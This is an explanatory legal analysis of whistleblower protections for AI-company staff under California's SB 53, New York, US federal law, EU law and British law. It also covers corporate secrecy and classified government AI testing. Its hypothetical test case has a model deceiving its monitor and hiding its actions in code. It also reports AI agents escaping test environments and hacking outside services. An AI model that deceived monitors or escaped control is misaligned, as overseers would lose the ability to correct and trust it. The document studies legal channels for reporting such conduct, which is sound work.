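An earlier version of SB 53 would have protected contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law excludes contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The rest of California's whistleblower law also generally protects only employees. AI companies rely heavily on contractors for work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so the law leaves out people who could be among the first to see an alarming finding. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but relying on this is risky.

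Outside evaluators are in a similar position. If METR found the shelved logs and told the attorney general, SB 53 would not stop the company from ending METR's access. The law also does not protect an employee simply for talking to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. That lack of protection would be a problem for someone in Tomek Korbak's position, whether or not OpenAI was right to fire him.

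SB 53's list of recipients closely follows the one in section 1102.5, and neither includes the press. The legislature preferred confidentiality partly because, according to its findings, publishing such a report could endanger people or make an incident harder to handle. That concern is reasonable if a log shows how to build a weapon or break into a computer system, but much weaker if the log shows only that a model hid its actions.

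The law makes no exception for an employee who has tried every permitted recipient without result. If the attorney general did nothing for six months, giving the logs to a newspaper would still be unprotected. The 2024 "right to warn" letter asked companies to tolerate public disclosure in this situation.

### Fighting retaliation

Suppose the company fires a covered employee three weeks after they report the logs. The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that had praised the employee's work until the report would struggle to meet this demanding standard.

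The employee can also ask a court for a quick order that applies while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. An order returning the employee to work might also restore their access to evidence, which a later payment could not do.

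SB 53 left the general $10,000 penalty for retaliation in place, although a company that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. LawAI thinks that a fine of this size won't deter a large developer, but that a lawsuit might, because the employee can seek damages and recover legal fees. An employee who lost valuable equity could claim far more than $10,000, though proving the equity's value at a private company might be difficult.

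Companies must also tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice or by sending one at least once a year and making sure each person acknowledges it. This should reduce the ignorance of reporting policies that AIWI found in its 2025 survey, before SB 53 took effect. But an engineer outside the safety team might not be covered, and so might never receive a notice.

### The first year of SB 53

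The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53. California decided that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising, because three of the four kinds of incident in the law's definition require injury, death or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack was primarily against another company. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. If it had not, an engineer outside the safety team could not have reported a missed deadline. A covered employee would have had a better argument, because an autonomous cyberattack is one of the three routes to a catastrophic risk. They would still have needed to connect the attack to possible damage of more than $1 billion.

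Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

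In November, Newsom's government recommended broader incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals would require new legislation. Broader reporting would help whistleblowers indirectly, because every new duty on a company creates a violation that any employee can report. For example, if California removed the exception for evaluations, section 1102.5 would cover a company's failure to report the deception in the evaluation version of the test case.

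Supporters of SB 53 can point out that it was never meant to be a complete system. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls it "a critical first step" that produces evidence for later laws. The argument is that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to choose detailed rules with confidence, so they should first make companies explain their practices and give public bodies ways to check what companies say. Employees can help with these checks because they know when a published framework doesn't match what happens at work. LawAI has many criticisms of SB 53 but considers it a major success that employees can now report a misleading safety statement to the authorities with legal protection.

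The AI Whistleblower Initiative was more critical of the recommendations that led to the law. It welcomed their support for reporting dangers even when no law has been broken, but argued that the protections under discussion fell short of international standards and differed little from those California already had.

No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public. This is weak evidence of how many people have used the law, because employees' reports are exempt from public records requests and an internal complaint may never leave the company. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of reports from covered employees, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. The first summaries may show whether anyone is using these channels.

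The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted against OpenAI by other means. His office subpoenaed the company over a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November 2026 he sued the company, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The lawsuit does not concern the treatment of a whistleblower, but it may encourage employees who doubt that any official would act on a report.

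### How New York differs

In New York, an employee with the same logs would have an advantage over most employees in California. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when the employer has broken no law. It covers employees in every job, former employees and many individual contractors. It has no computing threshold, and LawAI notes that the danger can involve serious harm to just one person.

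This would make both versions of the test case easier. A software engineer in New York would need a reasonable belief that the deceptive model posed a substantial and specific danger. They would not have to show that safety was part of their job, count 15 days or find a broken promise in the company's framework.

New York generally expects employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. The employee in the test case has already done this by giving managers the write-up. There are exceptions, including when the danger is imminent and serious or when the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. As in California, the law protects disclosures to supervisors and public bodies, but not to newspapers.

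New York has also passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days. The shorter deadline matters to whistleblowers because a company that fails to report an incident breaks the law sooner. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the RAISE Act with the laws in California and Illinois as measures built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

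### The gap in federal law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead protected employees who report on particular subjects, such as securities fraud, aviation safety and nuclear power. An AI researcher whose finding falls outside the protected subjects has no federal protection for reporting it, however dangerous the model is.

Employees of federal contractors are a partial exception. Federal law protects them if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to certain recipients, including members of Congress, an agency's inspector general and managers responsible for investigating misconduct. A separate statute gives similar protection to employees of defence contractors. Several frontier AI companies have federal contracts, so these laws could help the employee in the test case. The company could argue that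 the danger must be related to the contract. That link would be easier to show if the government was using the deceptive model or had paid for its development. The first statute also excludes some disclosures connected with intelligence agencies.

### Securities law and a stock market listing

Securities law sometimes covers a report of an alarming finding if the employee can show that the company misled investors about it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids retaliation against people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, and an SEC rule prohibits agreements that impede such reports. The ban on retaliation applies to both private and listed companies, and an employee who wins can get their job back and twice their lost pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so it doesn't cover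 an employee who is fired after telling a manager but before reporting to the SEC.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly listed companies, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, and also protects reports made inside the company or to a member of Congress. For a private company, the protection normally begins when its registration of shares with the SEC takes effect. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has committed one of several kinds of fraud or broken an SEC rule. They have 180 days to complain of retaliation to the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court if the department reaches no final decision within 180 days of the complaint. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that employees must prove that the report contributed to the punishment, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

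A listing also gives employees more statements to check, because a public company must regularly describe its business and risks to investors. The employee in the test case could reasonably challenge an annual report that praised the company's monitoring. Silence alone is harder to challenge. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission can support a private claim under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Other rules require particular disclosures, especially when a company first sells shares to the public, so an omission could still violate one of them.

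This protection depends on harm to investors, which can make it an odd fit for a danger to everyone. A company that frankly told shareholders its models might deceive it and escape its control could comply with securities law while continuing to build them. An employee would then have less to report, even though the danger would be the same.

A stock market listing also usually removes one way a company can put financial pressure on former employees. OpenAI could once threaten to exclude critics from the sales in which staff turned their shares into cash. When a company's shares trade on an exchange, former employees can usually sell them without its permission after an initial waiting period.

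Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect leaks to the press. *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) involved two auditors whom Boeing fired after they spoke to a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. The federal appeals court that covers Washington State and California ruled against them because the Act lists who may receive a protected report, and journalists aren't on the list. An AI employee in California who went to a newspaper would probably lose a Sarbanes-Oxley claim for the same reason, even if everything they told it was true.

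### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of the federal gap. It has sponsors from both parties and a companion bill in the House. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security failure that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also cover reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security.

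The wording about a failure to respond fits the test case closely. It would apply if the employee reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that shelving the write-up was an inappropriate response, whether the deception occurred in ordinary use or in an evaluation. The employee would not need to show that the company had missed a deadline, that the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or that more than 50 people might die.

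Staff could make protected reports to managers, federal regulators, law enforcement or Congress. Anyone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to federal court if the department didn't decide within 180 days. They could get their job back, twice their lost pay and other damages. Companies could not use employment contracts to make staff give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration.

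| Law | Covers contractors? | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Protects giving evidence to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, for covered employees and catastrophic risks | No |
| New York, section 740 | Many individuals | Yes | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, listed companies | Sometimes | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | No |

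Congress has not passed the bill, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if it became law, it would not add any protection for an employee who gave the logs straight to a newspaper. The bill would probably have a mixed effect on leaks. It would make confidential reporting safer, which could draw people away from the press, but a congressional committee that received a report could hold a hearing and make the finding public.

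### Could federal law override the states?

Federal law overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency, which could matter if the government took a close interest in a particular model.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. Congress seems less likely to do that soon than it was, since Transformer reported in December 2026 that none of the three major federal proposals to regulate frontier AI would override stronger state laws.

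If SB 53 were no longer in force, section 1102.5 would probably survive, because it is an employment law that applies to every industry. But the 15-day deadline, the duty to follow a published framework and the ban on misleading safety statements would end with SB 53. Those rules make shelving an alarming finding a violation that an ordinary engineer can report.

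## Protection under European Union and British law

An employee who gives the test-case logs to a newspaper might be protected in the European Union, though the main American whistleblower laws probably wouldn't protect them. The protection comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, which sets minimum standards that each member state had to write into its own law by December 2021. An employee would therefore go to court under national law, such as Irish or French law, which can be more generous than the directive but not less.

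### Who can report, and to whom

SB 53 gives its special protection to safety staff. The directive protects employees in any job, as well as self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also covers former staff, job applicants who learn something during recruitment, colleagues who help with a report, and colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish at work because of the report.

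The directive also protects organisations connected with the person who reports. If an evaluator in Paris reported the shelved logs, the company could not lawfully retaliate by ending its contract with the evaluator's employer. The directive's definition of retaliation includes blacklisting someone across an industry, which is relevant in a field as tight-knit as AI, although an informal blacklist would be hard to prove.

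A report must concern a breach of EU law in an area that the directive covers. The definition of a breach includes conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. People can also report breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to hide them. They don't have to be right, but they need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

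Employees can go straight to a public authority, although member states must encourage them to report to the company first if it could fix the problem and they don't expect retaliation. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within about three months. Authorities have similar deadlines, but in justified cases they can take up to six months to give feedback.

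If the employer then punishes the employee, the employee has to prove only that they made a report and suffered harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. This is easier for the employee than under SB 53, which requires them to show first that the report probably contributed to the punishment.

### When going public is protected

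Article 15 of the directive protects someone who publishes information about a breach if any of these conditions applies:

1. They reported it to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
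3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

The directive also leaves room for national laws that protect people who give information directly to the press.

In the test case, managers have shelved the write-up, but that alone doesn't satisfy the first condition, because the employee hasn't yet told an authority. If the employee told one on 17 March, they might have to wait until mid-June before going to a newspaper, or until mid-September if the authority had good reason to need longer. The model might already be on sale by then.

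An employee who wanted to publish sooner would probably rely on the danger to the public. The word "may" in Article 15 helps, because the employee wouldn't have to show that a disaster was likely. The company would reply that a model disguising a few actions in its code was not an emergency. No court appears to have applied the article to a case like this, so an employee who published early would be taking a considerable risk.

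All three conditions also require a breach of EU law. If the company's conduct is frightening but legal, the directive doesn't protect publishing it.

### Contracts and trade secrets

Article 21 of the directive removes much of the legal threat that confidentiality agreements create. Someone who makes a protected report or public disclosure isn't liable for breaking a secrecy agreement, and the company can't successfully sue them for defamation or for disclosing trade secrets. Under Article 24, no contract or company policy can waive these rights, and neither can an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers therefore could not have legally barred a former employee in Dublin from making a protected report.

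The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Log extracts showing the deception would probably meet this test. Handing over the model's weights or training code would be much harder to defend, since neither is needed to show that the model hid its actions. The directive doesn't excuse a separate crime committed to obtain the evidence, such as hacking into a manager's account.

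The directive leaves national security to the member states and doesn't override laws on classified information, so classifying a finding could remove these protections.

### Article 87 and the August 2026 date

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. The article was due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

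Shortly before that date, on 27 July, an EU law amending the Act took effect and delayed several important duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the delays mainly concern "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Article 87 kept its wording and its date, so protection began on 2 August as planned. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act, warned that some member states might be slow to put it into practice.

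Protection before August was less clear. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said that protection against retaliation would not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act until then, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the AI Act was a product safety law and that the directive already covered product safety. An employee could have made that argument in court, but would have risked their job if the court disagreed. They were safer if the conduct they reported also broke a law that the directive clearly covered, such as the EU's data protection rules.

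### The AI Office's reporting tool

The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier companies build. On 24 November 2025 it opened an online reporting tool, which AIWI called the first in the world dedicated to AI. AIWI isn't a fully independent judge, because it had some input into the policies behind the tool.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that people can send documents anonymously in any EU language, then use a secure inbox to follow progress and answer questions without giving their name. Anyone with a professional connection to a model's developer can use the tool, including contractors and suppliers. According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

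The AI Office commits to confirming receipt within seven working days and deciding within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, so if the AI Office leaves a report unanswered, a later public disclosure could be protected.

The European Commission also runs a form for general complaints about AI, and an employee in a hurry could confuse the two. The general form, the *AI Act Complaints Tool*, requires a name and contact details.

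The tool meets a need that AIWI's 2025 survey identified. One respondent said it would be extremely valuable to have a channel where sharing information was clearly authorised. The Commission appears to have published no figures on how many people use the tool. The directive requires member states to send the Commission annual statistics on reports to their own authorities, but places no similar duty on the AI Office.

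### Would the company have broken the AI Act?

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The test-case model is well above the EU threshold, and many of the Claude models below California's threshold probably exceed it too.

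| Duty | Would shelving the finding breach it? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including evaluation results | Possibly, if the company left the deception out |
| Test the model adversarially to identify and mitigate systemic risks | Possibly, if it ignored what the tests revealed |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks from development, release or use | Probably the employee's best argument |
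| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Probably not, because nobody has been harmed |

The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 also counts some deception that hasn't yet hurt anyone, so California's incident rule fits the test case better. But the Act's duty to assess and mitigate risks doesn't depend on an incident. The Commission told Soares that these risks include potential loss of control (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). A company that read about a model evading its monitors and changed nothing would struggle to show that it had mitigated the risk.

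This duty also makes no exception for evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Developers have to run adversarial tests so that they can act on the results. In that respect, the evaluation version of the test case is easier in Europe than in California.

### Does internal use count?

The harder problem is that the company hasn't released the model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity. Engineers in San Francisco who use an unreleased model to write code don't seem to be doing that.

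The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that experts had not agreed on how the AI Office could use its powers before a model's release, because the Act is product legislation focused on the moment of sale.

Another clue is in the Act's preamble, which says that the duties shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. If the test-case model were writing much of the code for the company's commercial products, the employee could argue that its use was essential to them, but that argument would fail if the model only drafted meeting notes.

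The two readings may also be compatible. The Act could require a company to manage risks throughout development, but only for models that it eventually sells in Europe. A company that had set aside a safety finding would then clearly be in breach on the day it released the model there. An employee might not have to wait until that day to report it, because the directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur. An internal launch plan with a date and no new safeguards would be useful evidence that a breach was likely.

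This legal uncertainty is a bigger problem for the AI Office than for the employee. The office can fine a company only if the Act covers what the company did, whereas the employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it does. The regulator's published interpretation is a good reason to believe so, though a national court could disagree.

The summer's escapes from test environments have made the question urgent. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) recounts in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Lawyers she cites think the research exemption puts such testing outside the EU's AI rules.

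The formal requests could help whistleblowers even if those lawyers are right. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first batch on 24 August, and that one topic was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a developer told the office that its monitoring worked but left out the logs, an employee could report the misleading answer.

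An employee might also know about an incident that the company failed to report. Soares writes that Brussels has acknowledged one such case, in which OpenAI models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI did not submit the report that the Act required. A worker in Dublin could count on protection under the directive if they told the AI Office about this on or after 2 August, but not if they did so in June.

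The AI Office can do more with a report than California's officials can. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. The powers over market access are of little use against a model that isn't on sale. The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

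### The same logs in San Francisco, Dublin and Paris

An employee in San Francisco can send the logs to the AI Office, but AIWI explains that protection against retaliation depends on having an employment contract under EU law. In the United States, SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among its permitted recipients, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to American officials but not to European ones. The employee would therefore be relying on anonymity, which offers little protection if only a handful of people had opened the logs. A covered employee would be protected if they sent the same evidence to California's attorney general.

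In Dublin, the employee could rely on Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, amended in 2022 to implement the directive. The Irish Act also protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. If the AI Act turned out not to cover unreleased models, the employee could still argue that the model was dangerous.

French law is broader still. The 2016 Sapin II law, amended in 2022, protects people who report in good faith, and without direct payment, a threat to the general interest, even if nobody has broken a law. It also lets them publish information they learned at work if the danger to the general interest is imminent or manifest. An employee in Paris therefore probably has the best legal position of the three in both versions of the test case.

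| Employee's location | Protected if they report to the AI Office? | Protected if they go to the press? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | No, only confidentiality | No |
| Dublin | Yes, if they reasonably believe there is a breach or a danger | Only under conditions like those in Article 15 |
| Paris | Yes, including for a threat to the general interest | Only under similar conditions, but a breach isn't essential |

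These protections may be weaker in practice. Much of an AI employee's pay can be shares in an American parent company, under a contract governed by American law. Even if an Irish court found that a dismissal was retaliation, the employee might still have to pursue a claim to the shares in the United States. Leaking also remains risky for anyone who can't wait a year to learn whether a judge considers the danger "manifest".

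### Staff in London

Britain left the EU before the directive's deadline, so workers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters depend on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to British employment law.

The British Act protects a disclosure if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of problem, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger can be past, present or likely in the future, and it counts even if no law has been broken. This matters because Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act for an employee to cite.

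The word "likely" could cause difficulty. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. Few AI researchers could say that a catastrophe is more probable than not. But the Act asks whether someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, and people can be in danger even if they probably won't be harmed. An employee who thought a deceptive model had a 5 percent chance of causing deaths might satisfy that test.

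The conditions get stricter when workers disclose information more widely. Workers can tell their employer or a lawyer fairly freely. They can also tell a "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other recipient on an official list, if they reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that recipient's remit. The list includes members of Parliament and the Health and Safety Executive, which handles dangers to the public from work activities. As of 2025, the list had no specialist AI body.

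To be protected when going to a newspaper, a worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain, which would normally rule out selling the story. They must also have already told the employer or a prescribed person, have reason to fear retaliation, or, if no prescribed person exists, have reason to fear that evidence would be destroyed. Going to the press must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal would consider who received the information, how serious the problem was, whether it was continuing and what the employer had done about it.

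The employee in the test case has already told managers, who did nothing. That would satisfy the British Act's condition about earlier reports, whereas the directive would require the employee to try an authority first. The British Act also requires no earlier report for "exceptionally serious" failures. But a tribunal has a great deal of discretion in judging whether a disclosure was reasonable. It might accept a careful disclosure to an experienced technology reporter and reject the same logs posted on social media.

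A London employee who sent the logs to the EU's AI Office would face the same strict test, because the office isn't a prescribed person in Britain.

| | EU directive | British Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must the report concern a breach of law? | Yes | No, danger to health or safety is enough |
| Can an ignored internal report open the way to the press? | Not by itself | Yes, if going to the press is reasonable |
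| Are self-employed contractors covered? | Yes | Some are |
| Who must prove why the employer acted? | The employer | Usually the employer, but a recently hired employee may have to prove the reason for a dismissal |

The British Act makes a confidentiality agreement void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Someone dismissed for making one can claim compensation without an upper limit, which matters to people with valuable shares. They can also ask a tribunal to continue their contract, and so their pay, until the case ends, but they must apply within seven days of the dismissal.

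Parliament has so far changed these rules little. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of subjects that workers can report, from April 2026, but didn't loosen the test for going to the press. Several private members' bills have proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but none had become law by the end of 2025. Ministers could make a smaller change without a new Act by issuing an order that adds the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, to the list of prescribed persons. Staff in London could then report to a body able to understand the logs.

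## Company secrecy and national-security classification

Whistleblower laws can help only people who have seen an alarming finding, and companies restrict which of their staff see one. Governments can also classify information, which makes unauthorised disclosure a crime and closes many of the reporting channels that employment law protects. In early December 2026 most frontier AI research was still a company secret rather than classified, but the US government was classifying parts of its own work on the most capable models.

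### Need-to-know rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic restricted knowledge of its most valuable training improvements to the staff who needed it. OpenAI similarly restricts information about projects to groups of staff called "tents". The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's tent before discussing it in shared office space. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI that summer, wrote that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and that the company ran several Slack workspaces with different permissions.

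OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened security in 2025. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI sped up its changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model that January. It moved some technology onto computers with no internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked outside connections unless someone approved them. In May, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model. Two people had to authorise access to the model's weights, and the company capped how fast data could leave its systems.

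These controls protect weights better than findings. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a cap on outgoing data may slow a thief enough for someone to notice. The logs in the test case might take up less space than a photograph, and an employee could copy the important page with a phone. Tents are a bigger obstacle to a leak because they stop most employees from seeing the page.

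### Good reasons for secrecy

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets something that took an enormous investment to build, and can strip out its safeguards. Training methods are easier to steal. Amodei said in March 2025 that some were $100 million secrets that came down to a few lines of code. The hacker who broke into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 took details from employees' conversations, so it is reasonable for companies to limit what staff discuss.

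Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A transcript from a bioweapons test might contain the steps the test was checking for, and a log of a model evading its monitor shows other people, and perhaps other models, where the monitor is weak.

A company could limit access to its model weights to a few dozen people and still let all staff read a one-page summary saying that a model had deceived its monitor. But the summary and the sensitive details are often in the same restricted folder, and managers have little reason to separate them. The effect on leaks is the same whether managers are worried about spies or bad publicity.

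Need-to-know rules reduce the number of potential leakers and also make an alarming finding harder to recognise. One team may notice that a model disguises its actions while another knows that the monitoring system has a gap. Neither would be especially alarmed without the other's information. An employee who suspects a connection has to request access and give a reason, which leaves a record. If the finding later appears in a newspaper, that record looks like preparation for a leak.

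### Tracing a leak

OpenAI reportedly uses such records to trace leaks with a custom version of ChatGPT, which can search internal documents, Slack messages and employees' email. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarises a February 2026 report by The Information, the security team gives the tool the text of a published article about the company's internal affairs. The tool then finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

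A made-up example shows why the method could be powerful. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and an article contains three internal facts. The first was in a document that 300 people could open, the second in a channel with 150 members and the third in a file open to 60. If access to each were independent, an average of only about 0.3 innocent employees would have had access to all three (3,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02), so the leaker would probably be the only name on the list. In practice, members of one team tend to have access to the same material, so the list might have 30 names, which is still few enough to interview.

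Every additional detail therefore narrows the search, and need-to-know rules shorten the list of suspects before it starts.

However, access to a document is weak evidence that someone leaked it. The source may have heard about it from a colleague, and someone with good reason to read it may have told nobody. An email search would also find messages to outside evaluators, and the October dismissals showed that OpenAI and its staff could disagree about which of those were allowed. AIWI reports that legal scholars questioned how the tool fits with California labour law. A company that used the tool to identify and punish someone who had reported to the attorney general would risk a retaliation claim.

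The public knows about the tool only because an insider described it to a reporter, so it didn't deter everyone. That insider disclosed a security practice that many colleagues might have known about, and might have been more cautious with a document that only a few had read.

### How much frontier AI work is classified

Military contracts account for the most visible classified work. Anthropic was at first the only AI company whose models were available in classified settings, through third parties, according to a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to provide models for classified use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that engineers with security clearances will help the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." It adds that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would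 need a separate agreement. By May the Pentagon had signed up several more suppliers for its classified networks, though Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not said when their models would be available there.

Government testing is the second classified area. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration test a Claude model in a top-secret setting to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

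By its own terms, the order doesn't authorise a compulsory licence for new models, but Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, noted that the order doesn't specify how the government would obtain a model from a developer that declined to take part. The firm expected the process to run as a classified intelligence function. Developers will receive the results only "as appropriate", so the NSA could find something alarming about a model and not tell the people who built it.

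The White House finished the testing framework in August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that models under review would stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and that the company's own employees would have limited use of them. Fewer people would then come across misbehaviour by accident, as the employee in the test case did. Companies were also told to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, so an early version that staff were already using to write code would probably not be under review.

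Outsiders have had little success in getting the framework released. Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information lawsuit on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework "very partly". Officials later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

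The government may also have stopped publishing some of its AI test results. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its evaluations. Budd asked for publication to continue where possible.

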